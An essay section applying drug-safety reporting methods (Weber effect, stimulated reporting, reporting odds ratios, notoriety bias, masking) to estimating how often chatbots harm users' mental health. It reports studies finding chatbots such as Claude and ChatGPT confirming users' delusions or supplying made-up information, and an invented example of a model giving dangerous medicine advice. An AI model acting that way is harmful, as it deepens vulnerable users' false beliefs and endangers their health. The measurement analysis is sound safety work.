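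More importantly, OpenAI's percentages count people who seem to be in trouble, whatever the reason. They include people who were manic before they opened the app and people whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a crisis line. They leave out people who hide their symptoms from the chatbot or fall ill after they stop using it. The rate at which ChatGPT responded badly would be a closer measure of the harm it causes. OpenAI reported that an update had cut the rate of undesirable responses by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not give the starting rate, so nobody outside the company can work out how many bad responses remained.

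Sharma and colleagues measured what the chatbot did, using conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of all conversations, which by their definition means that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information. They found signs that this distortion had actually occurred in 0.048%, for instance because the user had acted on a false belief. They regard the second figure as a lower bound. Because they graded each conversation on its own, they could not follow a belief that grew over months of separate chats.

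### Counting from medical records

Hospital records can show what happened to a person outside the chat. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI. The notes came from the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to remove chance matches, which left 73 people.

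In 28 of the 73, the notes described chatbot use that had made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot, and the other 17 had used one for something harmless, such as finding recipes. The two people who classified the patients agreed 86% of the time, and a third settled the rest. The first group of 28 is 0.013% of all the patients. Seventeen people in that group were having their first psychotic episode, so a warning aimed only at people with a known psychotic illness would have come too late for most of the group.

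The search could find a case only if the patient came to Vanderbilt, mentioned the chatbot, and had a clinician who wrote it down. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that even patients who admit to using a chatbot may not disclose what they told it. The search also required a psychosis diagnosis, so it excluded anyone whom a chatbot had made suicidal but not psychotic. The 215,712 patients must include many who never used a chatbot, so 0.013% is not the risk to users. ChatGPT appeared in the notes for 15 of the 28 cases, though press coverage can affect which product people name.

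In the Danish study, Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, and the harms included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as well as delusions. That is about 0.07%, or five times the Vanderbilt share, but the Danish study's broader definition of harm could account for much of the difference. Such entries became more common over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but a search of written notes cannot show how many cases went unrecorded.

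### Why these numbers do not confirm one another

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. I think this is a mistake, and an easy one to make because the published percentages look similar.

| Study | Share | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% | People with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | ChatGPT users in one week |
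| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% | Conversations in which Claude could have severely distorted someone's view of reality | Claude conversations in one week |
| Aarhus University | About 0.07% | Patients whose notes suggest that a chatbot harmed their mental health | Psychiatric patients in one Danish region |
| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes describe a chatbot making it worse | Mental health patients at one US centre over 40 months |

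One estimate supports another only if an error in either would have made them disagree. If OpenAI's figure were ten times too high, the Vanderbilt researchers would still have found 28 patients. The percentages also depend on choices unrelated to how many people were harmed. If the Vanderbilt team had been able to divide by only the patients who used chatbots, their percentage would have been higher with the same number of cases.

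To learn what share of chatbot harm people report, researchers would need to count the same kind of harm in two ways, in the same population and period. The simplest method would be for a hospital to ask each patient with that kind of harm, or a relative, whether anyone had told the developer. If the hospital found 38 such patients and the developer had been told about two of them, the reporting fraction for that group would be about 5%.

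Vaccine researchers have used a more elaborate version called capture-recapture. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) linked American vaccine reports to data from two other studies of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after rotavirus vaccination, and found that the reporting system had captured 47% of the cases. Suppose a chatbot's developer has 60 reports of psychiatric admissions in some region, the hospitals there find 100 such admissions in their notes, and 6 people are on both lists. The developer has then heard about 6% of the hospitals' cases. If it also heard about 6% of the admissions that the hospitals missed, its 60 reports are 6% of a total of about 1,000.

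That last step assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. If psychiatrists who record a patient's chatbot use also urge the family to complain, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of 1,000 too low. The developer and the hospitals would also need permission to compare names. And the estimate would leave out people who were harmed but never admitted to hospital.

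## Reading a rise or fall in reports over time

A company can use complaints to track changes in the harm a product does, without knowing what share of harmed people complain, as long as that share stays the same. Complaints then double when harm doubles. But the share can change, and drug researchers have closely studied two possible reasons: how long the product has been on sale and how much publicity it has had.

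### What Weber saw

The Weber effect is the claim that reports on a new drug rise for two years and then fall. It comes from J.C.P. Weber's 1984 analysis of British reports on seven anti-inflammatory painkillers, and other researchers later treated it as a rule for drugs in general. If the rule held for chatbots, complaints about a new model would rise and then fall whether or not anyone fixed the problems.

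Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, point out that the usual summary omits Weber's explanation that the decline came from fewer reports of mild and trivial reactions. Doctors kept reporting serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, at a fairly constant rate. The British regulator was also asking doctors at the time to pay special attention to side effects in a drug's first two years, so the later decline may partly reflect doctors following that request.

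*Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs* (Arora, Jalali and Vohora, 2017) describes a 2004 American study that found the same pattern for the same class of painkillers. Results for antidepressants were mixed. *Adverse event reporting with selective serotonin-reuptake inhibitors* (2003) describes a Weber pattern for fluvoxamine but not for fluoxetine, paroxetine or sertraline. Reports on fluoxetine (Prozac) peaked in its third year and again in its tenth and twelfth. The paper suggests that reports peak a year or two after regulators approve a drug for a new use. Reports about a chatbot could similarly peak after it gains a voice mode or a memory, since new features attract new kinds of use.

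### Testing the rule on more drugs

Hoffman and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They counted quarterly reports for up to four years on 62 drugs that the FDA had approved from 2006 to 2010, each with at least 1,000 reports. Counts typically climbed for about three quarters and then stayed roughly level. They had enough data on 42 of the drugs to check the third and fourth years, when reports should fall if Weber's pattern holds. Reports fell significantly for 6 of these drugs, rose significantly for 14, and showed no clear trend for the other 22.

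Four of the five researchers worked for AdverseEvents, a company that sold analysis of the FDA's reports, and the company paid for the study. Its press release, published by Fierce Pharma as *Adverseevents Debunks Previously Accepted Limitation in the Use of Faers Data*, shows how useful the result was to its business. Still, the reports are public, and Chhabra and colleagues had already looked for the pattern over five years of reports on drugs approved in 2006 and had not found it.

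The bigger problem is that neither team knew how many people were taking the drugs. The number of users usually grows after a launch. If it doubles while reports stay level, the number of reports per user has halved. Annual reports to the FDA's database also more than doubled between 2006 and 2010, as Arora and colleagues note, so a drug with a level count in those years made up a shrinking share of all reports.

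In *Identifying patterns of adverse event reporting*, FDA researchers McAdams, Governale and colleagues (2008) had already divided the number of reports by the number of prescriptions for four blood-pressure drugs. They found no peak in the second year, but for all four drugs, serious reports per prescription were highest in the first year and then fell continually. Reports that patients and health professionals sent directly to the agency also fell continually after the first year.

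Arora and colleagues, two of whom worked for the drug maker Sun Pharma, examined 15 drugs used in cancer care. None matched Weber's pattern exactly, though one came close. For seven of the drugs, they could also estimate units sold by dividing sales revenue by price, and so calculate reports per thousand units. That rate fell in the second year for five of the seven. The choice of measure can change the apparent trend. For the lung cancer drug pemetrexed, the number of reports peaked in the second year, but reports per unit sold fell throughout the five years.

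So reports per user often start high and fall, but the two-year peak is not a general rule. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* also gives some support to Weber's point about mild reactions. For all five drugs it covers, the ratio of serious to non-serious reports was higher after the first six months. Japanese companies have to prompt doctors for reports during those six months, which may explain some of the difference.

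Researchers still use the term "Weber effect" loosely. *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* describes a "typical Weber effect" in American reports that peaked in 2019, although the drug, which reduces bleeding, had been on sale for decades by then. Calling a peak a Weber effect doesn't explain what caused it, so each peak needs its own explanation.

### Do safety alerts bring in reports?

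Largely the same team from AdverseEvents also tested stimulated reporting. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared reports on 100 drugs before and after an FDA safety alert for each. Reports may rise after an alert simply because more people are taking the drug, so the team also measured the change in the same way around a sham alert for each drug, a date five quarters earlier when the FDA had announced nothing.

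Only 43 drugs had been on sale long enough for this comparison. Within six months, reports rose by at least 1% for 21 of them after the real alert and for 25 after the sham alert. (The paper's summary gives these numbers as if they were out of 100.) Reports rose by 50% or more for seven drugs after the real alert and for seven after the sham alert. On this evidence, the typical alert does not change the total number of reports.

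Hoffman and colleagues then counted only reports of the event that the alert had warned about. Among 61 pairs of a drug and an event, reports rose by 50% or more over a full year for 17 pairs after the real alert and for 33 after the sham one. Taken at face value, this odd result would mean that warning people about a side effect makes them report it less.

The timing of the sham dates offers a better explanation. Suppose the FDA issued an alert in the first quarter of 2009. The sham date falls in the last quarter of 2007, so 2008 is both the year after the sham alert and the year before the real one. If reports rose during 2008 and helped persuade the FDA to issue the alert, the sham alert will seem to have caused a surge. The real alert will seem to have had little effect, because the researchers compared 2009 with a year when reports were already high. A sham date is a fair comparison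 only if it is well away from the build-up to the real event.

Moore, Morrow and colleagues (2020), who had no commercial interest to declare, used a different method in *US Food and Drug Administration Safety Advisories and Reporting*. They chose 16 FDA safety communications from 2010 to 2015 and compared reports from the two years before each one with reports from the year after, leaving out the quarter of the announcement. For each drug, they checked whether the event in the warning made up a larger share of the reports afterward.

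They could not analyse two of the drugs. For seven others they found no significant change, and for three they found a modest increase. For the remaining four, the odds that a report concerned the event in the warning rose at least 3.9-fold:

| Drug and event | Reports of the event, two years before | Reports of the event, one year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pioglitazone (diabetes), bladder cancer | 63 of 700 | 1,351 of 1,687 |
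| Canagliflozin (diabetes), fractures | 4 of 5,964 | 44 of 3,323 |
| Topiramate (epilepsy), cleft palate in babies | 16 of 1,891 | 38 of 899 |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure), poor absorption of food | 63 of 526 | 69 of 200 |

Bladder cancer rose from 9% of the pioglitazone reports to 80%. The FDA received an average of about 8 such reports per quarter before the warning and about 338 afterwards.

A rise like this does not show whether the drug causes the event. One of the three modest increases was for insulin glargine, where cancer rose from 4.7% to 7.2% of the drug's reports after the FDA's warning in 2009. In 2011 the agency announced that the studies behind the warning were inconclusive. But more than 10,000 people sued over pioglitazone and bladder cancer, and the cases settled for $2.4 billion in 2015. Moore and colleagues observe that lawsuits on this scale may reflect serious and widespread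 harm as well as lawyers' successful advertising for clients.

### Why a typical effect near zero hides the surges

Hoffman and colleagues summarised their results with medians, which extreme cases barely affect. The 14 ratios that Moore and colleagues could calculate run from 0.5 to 40.6, where 1 means no change, and their median is about 1.5. If pioglitazone's ratio had been 4,000 instead of 40.6, the median would have been the same. The median shows what usually happens after an alert, but someone whose own product is in the news needs to know how bad the worst cases get.

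Alerts also differ greatly in how many people hear about them. Hoffman and colleagues had no data on news coverage, so their 100 alerts probably include many that few patients noticed. Studies that start from news coverage find larger effects. The review *Health Scares* cites an association between newspaper stories about side effects and more reports on the HPV vaccine.

In New Zealand, patients had switched to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, and reports about it rose after journalists covered complaints. According to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, the national reporting centre received an average of 6 reports a month before the coverage, 25.5 a month after newspaper stories, and about 79 a month during four months of television items. Some of the extra patients may have had real symptoms caused by expecting trouble (the nocebo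 effect), so more frequent reporting may not explain the whole rise. Reports about two reformulated thyroid drugs surged even more.

An AI company that has released 50 updates without a surge of complaints can't conclude that publicity has no effect on its users, because most of those updates may have received no publicity.

### Lawyers and their advertisements

American law firms advertise on television for people injured by a drug, and drug makers facing the resulting lawsuits often argue that the advertisements produced the adverse event reports. Tippett and Chen tested this in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, using 412,901 reports on 28 groups of drugs and 53,765 advertisement broadcasts from June 2015 to June 2016. They found no significant relationship between the amount of advertising and the number of reports in the following weeks.

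The same analysis did find that reports were about 19% higher in the week after an FDA safety action and about 9% higher in the week after the drug appeared in the news. Reports also rose with Google searches for the drug. But all these factors together explained only about 4% of the variation in weekly reports, so they would be little help in predicting the number of reports in an ordinary week.

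Lawyers can add to the count even without advertisements, because they file reports themselves. They filed 6% of all reports in this study and only 0.6% for the median drug. For testosterone they filed 68%, in bursts many weeks after the advertising peaked. Moore and colleagues note that reports from lawsuits typically arrive months or years later, so a one-year study that looks for effects within a month or two would miss many of them.

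One study found that lawyers' reports did not meaningfully distort the known safety signals for two drugs. Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan of the FDA replied with a much broader check, described in *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019). They ran the agency's search for signals twice, with and without the reports related to litigation, and got 209,198 statistical signals in all. About 90% appeared both times. About 4%, or more than 8,000, appeared only without the litigation reports, because reports from lawsuits can make an event so common in the database that it no longer stands out for other drugs.

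Again, a single drug can differ greatly from the average. Muñoz and Dal Pan classed 65% of the 27,918 reports on metoclopramide, a stomach drug, as related to litigation. An AI company should record whether a lawyer sent or prepared each complaint, so that it can repeat its counts without the complaints that involved lawyers. It should keep those complaints, since a person with a lawyer may also have been harmed.

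### Checking a rise after a model update

Suppose a company replaces its chatbot's model and complaints go up. The drug studies suggest a procedure:

1. Compare the new model with the old one at the same age. If the new model draws 30 complaints per million users in its second week, the right comparison is with the old model's second week. The old model's current rate may have fallen simply because its users have grown tired of complaining.
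2. Divide by the number of active users, or by hours of use if they are available. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that most studies of rising drug reports have ignored how many people took the drugs.
3. Plot the complaints twice, once by the date the company received them and once by the date the problem began. Moore and colleagues had to give up on the stop-smoking drug varenicline because the FDA had received 26,000 overdue reports of older events in a single quarter. On a chart of dates received, this would look like a sudden catastrophe.
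4. Mark everything that could have changed how many people complain, including news stories, lawsuits, campaigns and new complaint forms.
5. Measure the change at the date of the update, then measure it in the same way at sham dates when nothing happened.

Several of these things can change at once. In Italy, reports on vaccines rose from 7.9 to 11.1 per 100,000 inhabitants between 2016 and 2017. *Did the New Italian Law on Mandatory Vaccines Affect Adverse Event Following Immunization's Reporting?* notes that parliament was debating compulsory vaccination at the time, a new reporting website had become fully active, and more children were being vaccinated.

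### Two surges that look the same

The numbers below are invented. A company releases a new model, and some users complain that it gave them dangerous advice about their medicines. At the start of week 6, a television programme covers the problem. At the start of week 10, the company rewrites the system prompt to make answers shorter, and the model often no longer tells people to check with a pharmacist. The company makes this table at the end of week 12.

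| Week | Active users (millions) | Complaints received | Per million users | Complaints by week of the bad answer | Per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 | 10 | 48 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 10 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 10 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 40 | 10 | 64 | 16 |
| 6 (television) | 4 | 120 | 30 | 64 | 16 |
| 7 | 4 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
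| 9 | 4 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 (new prompt) | 4 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 30 |
| 11 | 4 | 120 | 30 | 120 | 30 |
| 12 | 4 | 120 | 30 | 80 | 20 |

Over the first three weeks, the number of complaints received rises from 10 to 40. The number of users also quadruples, which accounts for the rise, so the rate stays at 10 complaints per million users.

The two later surges are hard to tell apart when complaints are counted by the date the company received them. Both reach 120 complaints a week, and in both the average rate rises from 10 per million in the two weeks before the event to 25 per million in the two weeks starting with the event.

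The dates of the bad answers distinguish the two cases. The average falls from 16 to 13 per million around the television programme, but rises from 10 to 30 around the new prompt. The programme led people to write in about advice they had received at various times since the release, whereas the complaints after week 10 are about new answers.

The company still has to take the first surge seriously, even though television prompted it, because the 120 extra complaints may all be true. If they are, at least 16 users per million got dangerous advice each week in the first six weeks, when the company had been counting 10. The programme raised the share of harmed people who complained, which gave the company a better view of a problem that had been there from the start, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model got worse in week 6.

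In the last row, complaints about answers from week 12 seem to have dropped from 120 to 80, but only because some people take a week to write in. The most recent weeks on a chart like this will nearly always look better than they were, so the company should wait before announcing that the problem is easing.

For the sham test, the company can pretend that the prompt changed at the start of week 3, 4, 5, 7 or 8 and repeat the calculation with the dates of the bad answers. The rate stays the same for the first three sham dates and falls for the other two, so the tripling at the real date stands out. Week 9 is unsuitable because the two weeks starting then would include week 10, when the new prompt was in use.

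Five sham dates are too few, though. Even if the new prompt had made no difference, the real date would show the largest rise of the six about one time in six. Lowering that chance to one in twenty takes 19 sham dates, which the company could find in the previous model's history. They should be far enough apart that no two use the same weeks. Real complaints vary much more from week to week than these invented ones, so some sham dates will also show large rises, and the company needs to see those before it decides that the rise at the real date is unusual.

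### Where the procedure can fail

The dates users report may be wrong. A user who knows that the company updated the model on 3 March may sincerely remember the trouble as starting that day. If the company has permission to read the transcript, it should take the date from there. That works for a single bad answer, but a belief that grew over four months of conversations has no clear starting date.

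A fault and the publicity about it can also arrive in the same week, especially when the update itself is news. The company then cannot use the charts to separate their effects on reports. It would need evidence that publicity affects less easily, such as how the old and new versions answer the same prompts.

Comparing models at the same time after release works only if they were released in similar ways. When a company forces everyone onto a new model overnight, complaints will probably bunch together in the first few days. When users can choose to switch, the keenest switch first and complaints are likely to be more spread out. A forced replacement should therefore be compared with an earlier forced replacement.

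A fall in complaints after a repair needs the same checks as a rise. Users may have given up on complaining, or the people the model harmed may have left, which removes them from both the complaints and the count of active users. Following Weber's observation, the company should chart serious and mild complaints separately. If only the mild ones have declined, people may be tired of reporting them.

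Drug researchers measured these patterns in quarters and years, so their results don't show whether complaints about a new chatbot should settle down after three days or three months. A developer can start to find out by plotting weekly complaints per million users after each of its past releases. If the curves have similar shapes, it will know roughly what to expect from the next release. If they differ as much as those for the cancer drugs, it should not expect any particular shape.

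## Correcting for publicity when comparing models

People outside the companies rarely know how many users a chatbot has, so they can't compare chatbots by their rates of harm. Like drug regulators, they can use disproportionality analysis instead. If delusions make up 4% of the complaints about one model and 1% of the complaints about all the others, that model stands out, however many people use it. But a news story linking one product to one kind of harm can also make that product stand out.

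### The two-by-two table

The calculation needs four counts. These are invented.

| | Delusion reports | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 (a) | 960 (b) | 1,000 |
| All other models | 60 (c) | 5,940 (d) | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides Model A's share of delusion reports by the share for the other models:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = (40 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (60 ÷ 6,000) = 4.0

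The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds, which here means delusion reports divided by all other reports:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (40 ÷ 960) ÷ (60 ÷ 5,940) = 4.1

If reports of the event have no association with the product, the ROR should be around 1, as Candore, Monzon and colleagues explain in *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*. Chance can push it up or down, so reviewers also calculate a 95% confidence interval. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* gives the formula:

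95% interval = e^[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

For Model A the square root is 0.207, and the interval runs from 2.7 to 6.2. Small counts make the interval wider, so a high ROR based on a handful of reports will often have a lower limit below 1. A common rule, which Cutroneo and colleagues give, is to flag a product if the lower limit is above 1 and there are at least three reports. Model A easily meets both conditions, so it would be flagged.

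Passing the rule means that someone should read the 40 reports. When Candore and colleagues applied this kind of rule to serious reports in the European database, it flagged 44,826 drug-event pairs. Only 4,460 of them, about 10%, were on the study's list of known side effects.

A higher ROR doesn't mean a more dangerous product, either. Suppose a coding assistant and a companion app have a million users each, and each draws 50 delusion reports. The coding assistant also draws 4,950 complaints about other things, mostly bad code, while the companion app draws only 450. The companion app then has an ROR of 11 compared with the coding assistant, although both have the same number of delusion reports per user. If the companion app's login page broke, the extra complaints would lower its ROR without any change in delusion reports. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these ratios to compare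 the safety of drugs.

The method also needs a varied comparison group. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) assumes that the other reports cover a diverse range of products, most of them unconnected with the event. That is reasonable for a database of thousands of drugs, but a chatbot database might cover a dozen similarly trained models. If all of them encouraged delusions equally, each would have an ROR of about 1, and the analysis would miss the problem.

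### What one news story can do

Suppose a newspaper reports that Model A encouraged a man's delusions. Sixty more users of Model A then send in reports of delusions from the past year, and the other three counts stay the same. The ROR becomes (100 ÷ 960) ÷ (60 ÷ 5,940) = 10.3, with an interval from 7.4 to 14.3, even though neither the model nor the number of people it harmed has changed.

The new interval does not overlap the old one, which would normally be good evidence of a real difference. But confidence intervals allow only for chance, not for systematic biases, as Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) point out in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*.

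The story brought in delusion reports and no others, so this is notoriety bias. The drug studies disagree about how often it happens.

### What happened with drugs

French researchers looked at reports in their national database before and after four safety alerts.

| Drug and event | Reports before | Reports after | ROR before | ROR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pergolide (Parkinson's disease), heart valve disease | 0 | 63 | None | 9,400 |
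| Statins (cholesterol), muscle breakdown | 25 | 63 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Atypical antipsychotics, stroke | 1 | 16 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Infliximab (arthritis and bowel disease), tuberculosis | 2 | 7 | 1,500 | 430 |

The number of reports rose every time. The ROR fell for infliximab, but the earlier figure is based on two reports and has an interval from 130 to 18,000, so the fall means very little. The statin figures exclude cerivastatin, the drug whose withdrawal prompted the alert, so reports of muscle breakdown also rose for other drugs in its class.

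Ravindra Reddy, K Viswam and colleagues (2019), in *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database*, concluded the opposite, that over-reporting due to notoriety bias does not exist in the FDA's database. They compared the ROR of 31 drugs in the four quarters before and the four quarters after the FDA issued an alert or changed the label. The ROR rose for 14 drugs and fell for 17, with no significant difference overall.

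Their result doesn't support such a strong claim. They tested whether the changes leaned in one direction, so falls for some drugs can hide large rises for a few others, much as they did in the medians for FDA alerts. Ravindra Reddy and colleagues themselves say that a few of the alerts had a strong and immediate effect.

A Dutch study looked at publicity that reached far more people than a label change does. In March 2007 the television programme *Radar* questioned the safety of statins and whether people should take them preventively. About 2 million people watched. A second broadcast told viewers where to report side effects. The national reporting centre had received 30 patient reports about statins in the previous four months and received 251 in the next four.

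van Hunsel, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2009), in *Media attention and the influence on the reporting odds ratio*, compared the RORs from before and after the broadcast and found a correlation of 0.83. Muscle pain rose from 34% of patients' statin reports to 44%, and joint pain from 10% to 19%. They found no significant change for the other six complaints that the programme had mentioned, such as depression and memory problems.

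This is decent evidence that the programme did not change the general pattern of complaints. It is weaker evidence that the RORs stayed at the same level, because the correlation would have been perfect even if the programme had doubled every ROR. Some complaints also had few reports. The share of reports that mentioned memory problems more than doubled, from 4 of 154 to 16 of 251, but the increase was not statistically significant.

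### Why the findings differ

Part of the explanation is that the pergolide alert linked one drug to one kind of damage, while *Radar* raised doubts about statins in general and patients wrote in with all sorts of complaints. The European Medicines Agency notes that publicity about a product as a whole disturbs disproportionality less than it disturbs raw counts.

The effect of publicity also depends on how many reports are already on file. France had no earlier reports of valve disease with pergolide, so the first few had a very large effect. If the database in the Model A example had been ten times larger, with 400 delusion reports about Model A and the other counts in proportion, the same 60 extra reports would have raised the ROR only from 4.1 to 4.7. A newly released model has few complaints on file and often gets a lot of press, so its ROR is especially easy to distort.

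Publicity can also change which product people blame. Bisphosphonates, a group of bone drugs, became known for causing osteonecrosis of the jaw, in which part of the jawbone dies. *Notoriety bias in a database of spontaneous reports* (Boissieu, Kanagaratnam and colleagues, 2014) describes 148 French reports of the condition, 143 of them involving bisphosphonates. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) was 3,448.

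They then looked for other drug-related risk factors in the bisphosphonate reports and, whenever they found one, assumed that the bisphosphonate was not the cause. Only 86 reports mentioned no other risk factor. Under this assumption of maximum bias, the ROR fell by 97% to 87, with an interval of 63 to 121, so the signal was still far from disappearing.

In 27 of the reports, the patient was also receiving chemotherapy, but the reporter did not list it as a suspect. In seven of these, the chemotherapy drug's product information mentioned the jaw condition. Someone who uses three chatbots might similarly blame the one they have read about.

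### When a surge uncovers real cases

Five of the 63 pergolide cases happened before the alert but were reported only afterwards. An alert can also make doctors look for damage they would otherwise have missed. Later studies confirmed that pergolide can damage heart valves, but an analyst who excluded every report received after the alert would have had none to examine.

A false alarm can look much like a real one, as it did with the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Up to 1998, the World Health Organization's global database held one report of autism after the vaccine. In 1999 it gained 42, compared with about 0.4 expected from the rest of the database. Fusaroli and colleagues attribute the jump to a fraudulent paper, since retracted, that claimed a link between the vaccine and autism. Reports of autism after other vaccines also increased.

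In both cases, there were almost no reports of an event, and then suddenly there were many. Only evidence from outside the reporting system could show that the drug was harmful and the vaccine was not.

The 60 new reports about Model A may all be true, too. Model A would then look worse than its rivals partly because more of its harm had been reported.

### How one product can hide another

Publicity about Model A also affects the results for models not mentioned in the story. Suppose that, among reports about models other than A, Model B accounts for 25 of the 60 that describe delusions and 975 of the 5,940 that don't. Before the story, Model B has an ROR of 2.0, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.2, so reviewers would flag it.

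Model B's comparison group includes Model A. The 60 new reports about Model A make delusions more common in that group, so Model B's ROR falls to 1.1, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.7. Reviewers would no longer flag Model B, although nothing about it has changed. Drug researchers call this masking. If reviewers take Model A out of the comparison group, Model B's ROR is 3.6 both before and after the story.

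Reports about COVID-19 vaccines caused masking on a large scale. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection* (Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres, 2023) found that these vaccines accounted for 49.2% of the reports that the WHO's database received in 2021. Many of these reports mentioned headaches. In the WHO, American and Japanese databases combined, the share of reports mentioning headaches rose from an average of 3.8% in earlier years to 14.7% in 2021. A drug that caused headaches therefore had to draw many more headache reports to stand out. The number of drugs with a headache signal was 221 with the vaccine reports included and 387 without them.

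The WHO's database lost an average of 40% of its signals for the 25 events that COVID-19 vaccine reports affected most. When Montes-Grajales and colleagues removed reports that listed only a COVID-19 vaccine, the number of signals across the databases returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level. The FDA's drug database lost no signals, because the United States keeps vaccine reports in a separate system.

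Masking can delay a warning for years. Fusaroli and colleagues give the example of the antidepressant venlafaxine, whose signal for muscle breakdown became visible only in 2010. Statins account for so many reports of muscle breakdown that they raised the expected number for every other drug. With the statin reports removed, the venlafaxine signal appears in 2003.

A surge of reports about one product can also create signals for others. *Impact of the vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 campaign on disproportionality indicator* (2024) examined 21 reactions with and without the COVID-19 vaccine reports. For most of the reactions that the vaccines were not known to cause, some signals disappeared when the vaccine reports were removed. The vaccine reports had lowered these reactions' share of the whole database, so the reactions looked unusually common for other drugs.

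The same could happen after a company retires a popular chatbot. If 10,000 users of the retired model complained about losing it and none mentioned delusions, Model A's ROR would rise from 4.1 to 11.1.

### Why news stories name ChatGPT most often

Chatbots have no public database of user reports like the FDA's, so someone comparing them might count how often each appears in news stories about harm. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched mainly Google News for articles about specific people who had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. The 71 articles they found were published between September 2025 and January 2026 and covered 36 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 51 articles, or 72%. Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, appeared in 10, all of them about minors.

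The 72% is a share of articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered would count ten times. This is easy to forget, and even the review's abstract describes suicide deaths as 35 of 61 "cases", although there were only 36 cases in total.

The search also favoured some products. It named only two chatbots, ChatGPT and Character AI, and included extra searches for "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide". Lawsuits probably affected the results as well. Of the 45 articles for which the researchers recorded information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues suggest that lawsuits make the most extreme cases more visible by giving journalists documents and identifiable people to write about.

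Most of the articles are little help in judging the cause. Only 4 of the 71 mentioned another possible explanation. Of the 61 articles with information about their main evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied mainly on police or medical records.

Even a perfect count of cases would have to be compared with how much people use each product. PPC Land reports the analytics company Similarweb's estimate of ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot websites, and Fortune (2026) reports ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market. The last column divides ChatGPT's share of the articles, 72%, by each of these shares.

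| Measure of use | ChatGPT's share | Share of articles ÷ share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic, January 2025 | 86.6% | 0.8 |
| App market, January 2025 | 69.1% | 1.0 |
| Web traffic, January 2026 | 64.6% | 1.1 |
| App market, January 2026 | 45.3% | 1.6 |

ChatGPT got either less coverage than its use would predict or considerably more, depending on the measure and the date. The earlier figures may be fairer, because many of the people in the articles had been talking to a chatbot for months before their crisis. But neither measure accounts for hours of use or the number of vulnerable users each product has.

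So the press count gives no good reason to think ChatGPT is more or less dangerous than its rivals. The count of ChatGPT cases in the Vanderbilt hospital records has the same limitation.

Character.AI looks more unusual. It appeared in 14% of the articles, but it had at most 6.6% of the web traffic in January 2026 if Similarweb's total includes it, since ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek together had 93.4%. The deaths of teenagers may attract lawsuits and reporters, the app may be riskier for teenagers, or both. That is enough to justify investigating how it affects minors.

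### Correcting the comparison

The simplest correction is to use only the reports received before the publicity. For Model A, this brings the ROR back to 4.1. The cutoff applies to the date a report arrived rather than the date of the event it describes, because many of the 60 people who wrote in after the story described older events.

This correction fails if there were few reports before the publicity, as with pergolide. It also needs a period with little publicity, which a company won't have if it releases a model in the middle of a year of stories about chatbots and delusions. Fusaroli and colleagues suggest plotting the ratio over time and marking warnings and lawsuits on the plot, which would at least show whether the ratio jumped when the news came out.

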